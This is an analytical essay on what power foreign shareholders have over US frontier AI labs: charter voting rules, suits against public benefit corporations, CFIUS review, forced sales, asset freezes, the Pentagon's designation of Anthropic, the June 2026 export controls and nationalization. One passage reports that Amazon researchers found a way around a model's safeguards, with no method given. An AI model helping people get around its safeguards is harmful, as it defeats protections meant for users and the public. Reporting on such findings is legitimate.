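Section 242 of the Delaware Code also requires a majority of a class of shares to approve any charter amendment that would alter that class's rights for the worse, and the founders' Class F share has no part in that vote. This protects Class A holders from an amendment that would harm all Class A shares, but it is much weaker against one aimed at foreigners, since American holders could probably outvote them. TSMC Partners would get a vote if the amendment harmed Class N, but Amazon and Google own most of that class.

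### What outside investors gave up when Anthropic listed

Outside investors had more formal power while Anthropic was private. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the charter in force shortly before the listing. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, elected one of the seven directors. The board could issue new stock by a simple majority, but some share issues, such as those for new employee share plans, triggered protections against dilution unless that director approved them.

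One director in seven can't block much but does attend board meetings and see board papers. Yasmin Razavi, the preferred holders' director, represented them as a group, and no Gulf or Singaporean fund is known to have had a seat of its own. US security reviews of foreign investment discourage funds from asking for one. After the listing, the preferred holders' seat became one of the three filled by the general vote, so the founders now decide who holds it.

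Investors also seem to have lost a way to remove the trust. In a 2026 paper, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School wrote that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and dismiss the directors it had chosen. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Fried's view that the trustees would usually back down if investors strongly objected to their plans, because "they don't want to be thrown out". AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier treated the same power as a flaw because it might leave the trust unable to do anything shareholders disliked.

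Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, finds that under the new charter the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This is one of the few uses of the employees' Class E stock. An outside shareholder who wanted to get rid of the trust would have to persuade both groups.

Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before making these changes, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026. Enough of them must have agreed, since the structure took effect. How the foreign funds voted isn't public, but they had a good reason to accept, because a listing would let them sell their shares and one vote in a hundred had never given them much influence.

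### OpenAI's foundation and Elon Musk's majority

OpenAI's investors have even less say in choosing directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That power doesn't depend on the size of the foundation's stake. Microsoft came out of the 2025 restructuring with a slightly larger stake than the foundation but no power to appoint the company's board.

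The foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Shareholders would have no vote on such a decision, though it could cost them a great deal of money.

SoftBank's planned 13% stake in OpenAI doesn't entitle it to elect a director. Its investment contracts with OpenAI are not public, and they could give it access to company information or a veto over certain transactions, as large investors in private companies often negotiate. Masayoshi Son chairs Stargate, but that is a separate venture and the post doesn't give him a seat on OpenAI's board.

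Some investors ask instead for an observer, who attends board meetings but can't vote. Microsoft had one at OpenAI until it gave up the position in July 2024. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, now observes the commercial board for the foundation. An observer would be valuable to a foreign government as a source of early warning, although the company would normally demand confidentiality.

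SpaceX's Class A shares have one vote each, and its Class B shares, which Musk and a few other insiders hold, have ten. According to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), Musk has a claim to about 42% of the profits and more than 80% of the votes.

The ten-to-one voting ratio accounts for most of that gap. In a simplified example with 100 shares, where Musk's 42 are all Class B and the other 58 are all Class A, Musk has 420 votes and everyone else has 58, which gives him 88% of the vote. His actual share is a little lower if other insiders' Class B shares are counted. A foreign fund with one Class A share in this example owns 1% of the company but has only 1 of the 478 votes, or about 0.2%.

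Humain's $3 billion of xAI shares would have become roughly 0.24% of SpaceX in the merger, with about 0.05% of the votes if they are ordinary Class A shares. Musk's voting majority, unlike the Anthropic founders' 50.1%, would shrink if SpaceX issued more Class A shares. But on the same assumptions, SpaceX would have to issue more than three and a half new shares for each existing one before Musk held less than half the votes.

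### What shareholders can find out

A private company's contracts with its investors determine how much it must tell them. Anthropic had an Investors' Rights Agreement, which was not public when loops wrote about it. Such agreements usually give large investors regular financial statements and sometimes a budget, and these rights usually end when the company goes public.

Listing replaces investors' private information rights with disclosure to everyone. Anthropic must now publish quarterly and annual accounts and report major events promptly. Under an American rule called Regulation FD, if Anthropic gives a large holder important information that could affect the share price, it must also tell the public, unless the holder agrees to keep the information confidential. A holder that agrees generally can't trade on the information until it becomes public or is no longer important. GIC, Singapore's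 sovereign wealth fund, can still meet Anthropic's executives, but the law entitles it to little more information than a small shareholder.

Delaware also requires public benefit corporations, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit and the interests of the people they affect. A foreign government would probably learn more from a lab's published safety reports than from these shareholder reports.

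The trust receives the information that would matter most to a foreign government. According to loops, Anthropic's charter before the listing required the company to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then try to stop the transfer through the directors it elects. A shareholder's right to inspect company records is much slower to use and mostly reveals decisions the board has already made.

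### Suing a public benefit corporation

If a lab is a Delaware public benefit corporation, its shareholders can sue over its mission, but other outsiders cannot. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this requirement. The people affected can include foreigners, but under section 365 the directors owe them no duty that they could enforce.

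At a private company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares between them. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Before Anthropic listed, GIC couldn't have sued alone because it held only 1%, and 2% was worth about $19 billion at the May valuation. Since the listing, anyone with $2 million of Anthropic stock can sue, which was about 24,000 shares at the offer price. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it is worth about $17 billion at its latest valuation. SoftBank owns at least that much, but a smaller state fund might need other shareholders to join its suit.

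Listing has made it far cheaper for a foreign government to sue a lab over its mission, but winning would still be difficult. A court will accept how the directors balanced competing interests if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved the decision. A Gulf fund might argue that Anthropic had ignored foreigners' interests by withholding a model from their country. The directors could answer that they had weighed those interests against security, and they would very probably win. If the US government had ordered the restriction, the suit would almost certainly fail.

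Shareholders may also have some power to enforce the rules of Anthropic's trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", whose trustees pursue a goal rather than serve beneficiaries who could take them to court for misconduct. The trust agreement instead allowed enforcement by groups of shareholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The passage gives no figures for either requirement. A long-term investor such as a sovereign wealth fund might qualify, but it could only make the trustees follow the trust's rules, which don't mention foreign shareholders' interests.

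A foreign holder could also sue over ordinary misconduct, such as a sale of cheap new shares to a politically favoured buyer. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a claim of this kind usually belongs to the company, in which case the company would receive any damages. The foreign holder would benefit only through its remaining stake, and the favoured buyer would benefit through its own. In 2025 Delaware made it easier for deals with controlling shareholders to survive such lawsuits. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas now lets listed companies bar shareholders with less than 3% from suing on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's listing valuation, 3% would have cost about $53 billion.

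### Influence without votes

All of this may understate what a large shareholder can do, since executives talk to their main investors whether or not those investors have votes. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, whose directors had no duty to increase investors' profits and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without needing anyone's consent. Microsoft and venture capital firms had almost no formal power, but they joined OpenAI's staff in campaigning for his return and helped to reverse the decision. He was back within five days, and two of the three remaining directors who had fired him resigned, as Time reports.

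But besides holding shares, Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which could have left the board running a company with almost no staff. A state fund can't offer a lab's researchers a comparable place to work. The episode is therefore better evidence of the power of employees, and of a partner that could hire them, than of the power of shareholders in general.

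Governments have also pressured a company by selling its shares. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales by the brand's Israeli licensee. Several US states responded by selling almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights. Unilever was also under pressure from customers, activist investors and lawsuits, so nobody can say how much the states' sales contributed to its decision. A foreign fund could try the same with a lab, though Anthropic has enough cash from its listing to ignore a fall in its share price for some time.

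Investors might also demand more votes in return for their money. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made a listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. Anthropic's experience makes that seem less likely, because it sold the public about $81 billion of shares with almost no effective voting power, and the price rose 17% on the first day.

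In both the OpenAI and Unilever cases, shareholders pushed for what top executives already wanted, against directors whose job was to protect a mission. A foreign fund that agreed with Anthropic's founders might similarly strengthen their position somewhat in a dispute with the trust, but neither case gives much reason to think the fund could change the founders' minds.

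## What US law can do to a foreign holder without taking the company

The US government can affect what a foreign holder gets from its shares in a lab without having any votes in the lab itself. It can block a fund from buying shares, force it to sell them, or freeze them. It can also restrict whom the lab may serve, which doesn't restrict the shares but may matter more to the shareholder's government.

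| Power | Statute | Trigger | Who decides | What courts can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment review | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act | A deal that gives a foreign investor control, or certain kinds of access or influence | A committee led by the Treasury; the president can block or undo a deal | The procedure, but not the president's decision |
| Forced sale by statute | A new act of Congress, such as the TikTok law of 2024 | Whatever Congress writes into the act | Congress, though the president enforces it | Whether the act is constitutional |
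| Asset freeze | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A national emergency over a foreign threat | The president, through the Treasury | Whether the order is lawful, with great deference on the facts |
| Exclusion from government systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | A finding that a product is a supply-chain risk | The head of the department | Whether the finding is lawful and has enough support in the record |
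| Export controls on the lab's models | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A judgement that exports endanger national security | The Commerce Department | Mainly whether Commerce broke the Constitution or exceeded its powers |

### When the government can review a purchase

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that examines foreign investments for security risks. It can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Control here means the power to decide important matters, which an investor can have with far less than half the votes.

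CFIUS can also review smaller investments in companies that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so only if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about the technology or data. A frontier lab probably qualifies, if only because it holds personal data about millions of people.

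A fund that buys ordinary Anthropic shares on Nasdaq gets none of those rights, so CFIUS normally has no power over the purchase. The rules therefore encourage foreign investors to take stakes with little formal influence. SoftBank's 13% of OpenAI is harder to classify. The exemption for purely passive investors applies only up to 10% of the votes, but the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint every director makes it difficult to call SoftBank's stake controlling.

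Most filings are voluntary. An investor must file if a foreign government owns at least 49% of it and it is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a company in the sensitive category. A quarter of Anthropic would have cost about $375 billion at the November offer price, and no state fund is known to hold a stake close to that size. An investor must also file if the lab would need an export licence to share its critical technology with that investor and the deal gives the investor control or one of the special rights. Certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from mandatory filing and from review of non-controlling stakes, but none of the main foreign holders comes from those countries.

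Many investors file anyway because CFIUS can examine an unreported deal years later. Once it clears a deal, it normally can't reopen the case unless someone gave it false information or broke the conditions of the clearance. Those conditions might bar the investor from certain laboratories or require it to remain a passive investor.

The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr in two stages, in 2016 and 2018, for about $245 million without notifying CFIUS. CFIUS later made Kunlun sell the app, which it did in 2020 for about $608 million. A case closer to frontier AI involved Prosperity7, a venture fund of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, which had led a $25 million funding round for the American AI chip start-up Rain AI. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the fund had sold its shares after a CFIUS review. A forced sale can leave the investor with a good profit, but it ends the investor's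 claim on the company's later earnings.

Courts can't review the president's decision to block or undo a deal. In *Ralls* (2014), a case about Chinese-owned wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the investor was at least entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A foreign fund can therefore win a fairer hearing, but it probably can't keep its shares by going to court.

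### The fast track for favoured investors

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, issued in February 2025, treats foreign investors differently according to their ties to China. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) summarizes the policy as scrutinizing Chinese investment more closely while encouraging investors from allied and partner countries, provided they avoid partnering with America's adversaries. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the promised fast track explicitly covers sovereign wealth funds and "advanced technology". The policy also welcomes passive investments from all foreigners, defining these as stakes without control, governance rights or access to technology. The policy is probably the closest thing in force to the pledge Bostrom wants, but it is a presidential memorandum that a later president could withdraw at any time.

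The Treasury is building the fast track as a "Known Investor Program", in which investors give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. The proposed criteria concern an investor's record with CFIUS and its links to sanctioned parties and adversary countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). They don't limit the program to particular countries. MGX might have to explain the Chinese connections of other firms linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, while GIC might meet the criteria more easily.

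The program isn't open yet. In September 2026 Chris Pilkerton, a senior Treasury official, said it was still in its pilot phase, and The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected start. CFIUS says that the pilot involves some of its most frequent filers and that the program will not change its jurisdiction. A known investor could get an answer sooner, but CFIUS could still impose conditions on the deal, and the president could block it.

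### TikTok and forced sale by statute

CFIUS acts on transactions, so it has little power over a foreign fund that bought a small passive stake and keeps it. Congress could pass a law targeting that fund, as it did with TikTok.

The first Trump administration had tried to act against TikTok without Congress. In August 2020 the president used CFIUS's statute to order TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business, and used IEEPA to ban the app. Two federal courts stopped the ban, partly because IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials". The order to sell led to a lawsuit, which the next administration put on hold.

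Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. It gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, after which app stores and hosting companies that kept the app running would risk fines of up to $5,000 per American user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. The court assumed that the law affected free speech, but held that preventing China from collecting data on 170 million American users was a good enough reason for it.

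A foreign fund ordered to sell its shares in a lab would probably have a weaker case than TikTok did, because owning stock isn't speech. The fund might argue that the order took its property and therefore required compensation. ByteDance made that argument in the appeals court and lost, partly because it was free to sell.

In practice, the outcome depended on the president. Trump repeatedly put off enforcement, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American app to a joint venture. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and MGX each received 15%, ByteDance kept 19.9%, and other investors, many of them existing ByteDance shareholders, received the rest. Vice President JD Vance had valued the business at about $14 billion, which many analysts thought was low.

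So a law against one foreign owner gave an Emirati state fund a chance to buy. The UAE is not an "adversary" under the act, which covers only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Congress would need a new law to force out the Gulf, Singaporean or Japanese holders. The Constitution probably wouldn't prevent this, but passing such a law would be politically much harder than acting against China.

The law also complicates Bostrom's idea of letting rivals invest. It treats a company as foreign-controlled if investors based in an adversary country own at least 20% of it, which is why ByteDance kept its stake to 19.9%. Bostrom suggested a limit of about 20% for any one country, so a lab could count as foreign-controlled if Chinese investors reached that limit. The law would apply only if the lab also ran a large app where users share content, and only after a finding by the president. SpaceX, which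 owns the social network X, might qualify.

A forced sale could deprive a holder of large gains even at a fair price. GIC's 1% of Anthropic was worth about $15 billion at the offer price. If GIC had to sell at that price and the company was later worth $30 trillion, GIC would have missed a gain of about $285 billion, ignoring dilution. A court could still find that GIC had received full market value for its shares.

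### What a frozen shareholder keeps

IEEPA, passed in 1977, allows the president to freeze foreign-owned property after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control carries out the freeze. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

The holder of frozen shares still owns them, and gains or loses as their price changes. But it can't sell them, vote them or borrow against them without a licence. If the lab pays a dividend, the money goes into a blocked account. The lab can keep operating as usual, because a freeze extends automatically to a company only if blocked persons own at least half of it.

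A freeze can last a long time. The United States froze the assets of Libya's sovereign wealth fund in 2011 to put pressure on Muammar Gaddafi. His government fell that year, but much of the fund's money stayed frozen. A fund whose shares in a lab were frozen might be unable to sell any while their price rose enormously and then collapsed.

IEEPA lets the president confiscate property only when the country is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals, and only from those responsible. In any other case, the United States earns nothing from freezing shares, so it has no financial motive to void a valuable stake. But a freeze also has fewer drawbacks for the United States than a confiscation and is easy to reverse. If a foreign government held $15 billion in American shares, a president might freeze them to win a concession in a dispute unrelated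 to AI.

Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists or whether the Treasury has chosen the right target, but they do check whether the statute allows the measure. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs. That ruling does little to help a foreign fund challenge a block on its property, because blocking foreign property is the measure the act most clearly authorizes.

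### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US government can also hurt foreign holders by acting against the lab they invested in. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared its Claude models a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered their removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion. Trump had already ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

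Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, largely sided with the company and found that the government wanted to make an example of it for its criticism. On September 25, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

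On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. As evidence, Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. The exclusion and Judge Lin's ruling against the parallel measures remained in force after the September decision.

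The dispute doesn't seem to have cost shareholders much. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between its February and May funding rounds, even though the designation came between them. The company still warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The case is also a small test of Bostrom's expectation that influential owners will defend a lab. The appeals court lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups including former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The list does not name any foreign state fund, nor does it name Amazon or Google as companies. Trade associations filed one of the briefs and may have represented some of these owners, who could also have lobbied in private. But the foreign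 funds, at least, did not publicly defend the company in this case.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it turned both models off for everyone.

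The order was formally a licence requirement. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic would need government permission for each export, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws.

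| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Foreign nationals may not use either model without a licence; Anthropic disables both worldwide |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users around the world |

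Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and a letter that five senators sent to the administration in August both confirm the June 12 order and the end of the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's June 26 letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time".

Investor countries got no special treatment in any of these documents. State funds from Qatar, Singapore and Abu Dhabi already owned Anthropic shares, but people from those countries lost access on the same terms as people from countries that had invested nothing. The first organizations to get Mythos 5 back were American, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. Even Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom presumably owned its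 stock, couldn't use the models for two weeks.

Alliances with the US did not help either. The MP Tom Tugendhat complained that British hospitals and companies had lost access in the middle of research, and a European Commission spokesperson said that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's foreign investors, including MGX and SoftBank, were not clearly better off. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

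### Whether the order was legal

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter was the first to control access to a running AI model.

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. One of the regulations cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Fable's users never see its weights or code, so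 it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released its technology to them. The government could answer that rivals can train their own models on a large number of Fable's replies.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more sympathetic to the government and thought the government's legal framework was plausible on its face. The law fits model weights best, but weights normally stay on the lab's own servers. A control limited to weights would therefore have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but few of its customers.

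Anthropic complied within hours. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong legal objection would have done little for a foreign user during the 18 days the controls were in force. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute.

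### Why shares don't secure access

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, warns against reading the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or other allies. In *The Anthropic episode*, he suggests it may have reflected a genuine security concern, or simply a disproportionate response. He seems right about the motive, since Americans lost access to the models too and the controls ended quickly. But a foreign government that relies on an American model has to plan for losing access whatever the motive.

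A shareholding is poor insurance against that loss. If Washington permanently barred a lab from serving foreigners, the lab would lose their business and its shares would probably fall. Suppose foreign sales account for 40% of the value of a $1.5 trillion lab. A foreign fund's 1% stake would fall from $15 billion to $9 billion just as its country lost the product. The shares would make up for the loss only if the lab earned much more from Americans. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that similar government action could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

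A government that wants access therefore has to seek it separately. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that small and middle powers negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control, and keep openly available models in reserve. Running a model domestically would have helped in June only if the country already had the weights, because the order also required a licence to transfer the models within a foreign country.

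Guarantees have the same weakness as other American promises. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation, where the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the five senators warned that the June order might similarly drive companies and governments to Chinese models, and asked how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users. They did not suggest that countries with shares in the labs should get better terms.

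## Nationalization and what foreign shareholders would be paid

If the US government nationalized a frontier lab, most foreign shareholders would have a constitutional right to payment, which they don't have when the government issues an export order. But the payment would reflect what their shares were worth on the day of the seizure, however much the lab earned afterwards. The government might be able to take control of a lab without buying their shares.

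### Who can order a seizure

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation", but it hardly limits what the government can take. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the power covers corporate stock as well as land and patents. Courts also interpret "public use" broadly, and in 2005 the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a redevelopment plan. A shareholder would therefore struggle to stop a properly authorized seizure and would mostly argue over the price.

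The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on who must authorize a seizure. During the Korean War, a few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The court ruled by six votes to three that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave Truman the power to do so. The court had no doubt that Congress could authorize such a taking.

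Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than the majority's. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when acting with the approval of Congress and weakest when acting against its wishes, with a "zone of twilight" in between where Congress has said nothing. In 1947 Congress had rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes, which counted against Truman. Congress has passed no law on seizing AI labs, so a president who acted alone today might be in the zone of twilight. If Congress voted down a nationalization bill first, the president's legal position would be weaker.

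Truman kept the steel mills for about eight weeks while the case went through the courts, and the owners had lost little when he gave them back. A government that controlled an AI lab for eight weeks would have ample time to copy its models, and a court order to return the company wouldn't undo the copying.

### Friendly foreigners, state funds and enemies

The constitutional right to compensation also covers foreign owners, provided their country is not at war with the United States. In 1917 the US government requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for two ships. It set the compensation at about $1.4 million, while the company claimed $4 million. A lower court dismissed the company's suit because the United States didn't recognize the Soviet government. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that an "alien friend" must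 receive the full value of its property at the time of the taking. That right didn't depend on how Russia treated American property or on whether the United States recognized its government.

The company waited almost 14 years just to establish that it could sue. The precedent fits SoftBank and TSMC well, but it fits sovereign wealth funds such as GIC, MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority less clearly, because the court noted that the claim before it was not made by or for a foreign government.

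Later cases leave it unclear whether state funds would be entitled to compensation. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a foreign state is not a "person" with a right to due process under the Fifth Amendment. But the compensation clause protects "private property" without mentioning persons, and in 1984 the Supreme Court read that phrase to include land owned by an American city. A fund organized as a separate company would also argue that its shares belong to the company and not to the state. It would probably win if it operated independently of its government, but a fund chaired by a national security adviser would be less likely to succeed.

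In *Silesian-American Corp. v. Clark* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the United States may confiscate enemy property in wartime without compensation. The case concerned two blocks of shares in a Delaware company. A Swiss firm was the registered owner, but the Alien Property Custodian, a wartime official, had found that the firm held the shares for a German company. He told the Delaware company to cancel the old share certificates and issue new ones to him, and the court upheld his order. It said the government may also take a friendly foreigner's property for the war effort and leave the courts to determine compensation later.

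The Custodian never had the original certificates and didn't need them, because an American company can replace a foreign shareholder by changing its own records. Keeping the certificates in Zurich or Abu Dhabi therefore gives no protection. The enemy rule also matters for Bostrom's hope that America's rivals would invest in its labs. If the United States and China went to war, Chinese shareholders could lose their whole stake without compensation, at the time they would most want the reassurance it offers.

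### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law people most often mention as a route to government control of AI. It once included a power to seize property, which the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis behind the steel case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (FindLaw). Congress let that power lapse in 1953, and the act no longer allows the president to take ownership of a company.

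The act still allows the government to put its orders ahead of everyone else's. A company must normally accept such an order and fill it first, at its usual price. Wilfully refusing is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which on a broad reading might include space in a data centre.

Nobody has settled whether the government could use this power to get a model on the government's terms. The rules let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The Institute for Law & AI considers a demand for Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions. The government would probably argue that it is asking for the same product, since the model's weights and capabilities wouldn't change. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are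 part of what it sells. Programmable Mutter, a blog on technology and politics, thought the government had a somewhat stronger legal case here than for its plan to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but an appeals court has since upheld that label.

Under a priority order, foreign shareholders would keep their shares and their part of the profits. Those profits could still fall if the government used so much of a lab's computing capacity that the lab had to turn away better-paying customers. Shareholders would have no claim for the lost business beyond whatever the government paid the lab.

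### Taking control without buying the company

Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million identical shares worth $2 each. Seizing them all at the market price would cost the government $200 million, but it could gain control by seizing 51% of them for $102 million and using those shares to choose the directors. The remaining shareholders might sue, claiming that the government had in effect taken their property too. Porcaro thinks that claim would be easier to win if the government shut the company down than if it kept the business running much as before.

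The government might be able to take control of Anthropic without buying half of it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's single share and the founders' single share together control the company but carry no claim on profits. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize just these two shares. He expects that it would have to pay something for them, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic then hoped to list. Buying the whole company at that price would cost about a fifth of annual federal spending, so the government would be tempted by the saving.

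The foreign funds would do worse if the government took only the two control shares than if it nationalized the whole company. GIC would receive about $14 billion for its 1% at the offer price if the government took every share. If it took only the control shares, GIC would receive nothing and would still own 1% of a company run by the US government. The price of those shares might fall a long way, since the new directors could put defence work ahead of profit and never pay a dividend. Porcaro thinks ordinary shareholders would have a surprisingly weak claim for that loss. Anthropic's legal form already allows its directors to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the trust may act against their financial interests.

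There are several reasons to doubt that the two shares would be so cheap or so useful:

- **The price of control.** Courts generally ask what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained. That favours Porcaro, because the trust would lose no income. But buyers of whole companies often pay 20% or 30% above the market price to get control. If a court awarded the founders and the trust a premium of 25%, the bill would be about $350 billion.
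- **The founders' exit.** The founders' share disappears if too few of them stay. A government that pushed them out could therefore lose its majority of the general vote within months, though it would still have the trust's share and four of the seven directors.
- **The other shareholders.** A judge could decide that taking control of a company in order to use everything it owns is simply taking the company. Porcaro himself calls the approach novel and says that a court might be sceptical.
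- **The staff.** Engineers could leave, as Porcaro also notes. Without them, the government would control a set of models that competitors would soon overtake.

The trust's share alone might not be enough. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so they could presumably overrule a government that had taken its place. That is probably why Porcaro's scenario needs both shares. loops found that before the listing, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. If the current charter has the same rule, a government that held the share could also block its conversion.

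The prospectus warnings may also help the government less than Porcaro suggests. They covered the risk that independent trustees might sacrifice profit for Anthropic's mission, and an investor could accept that risk without accepting that the Pentagon might replace the trustees. When the government hasn't formally taken someone's property, courts consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. A seizure of control would count against the government on the last factor, and a foreign fund's case would be strongest if the share price had collapsed.

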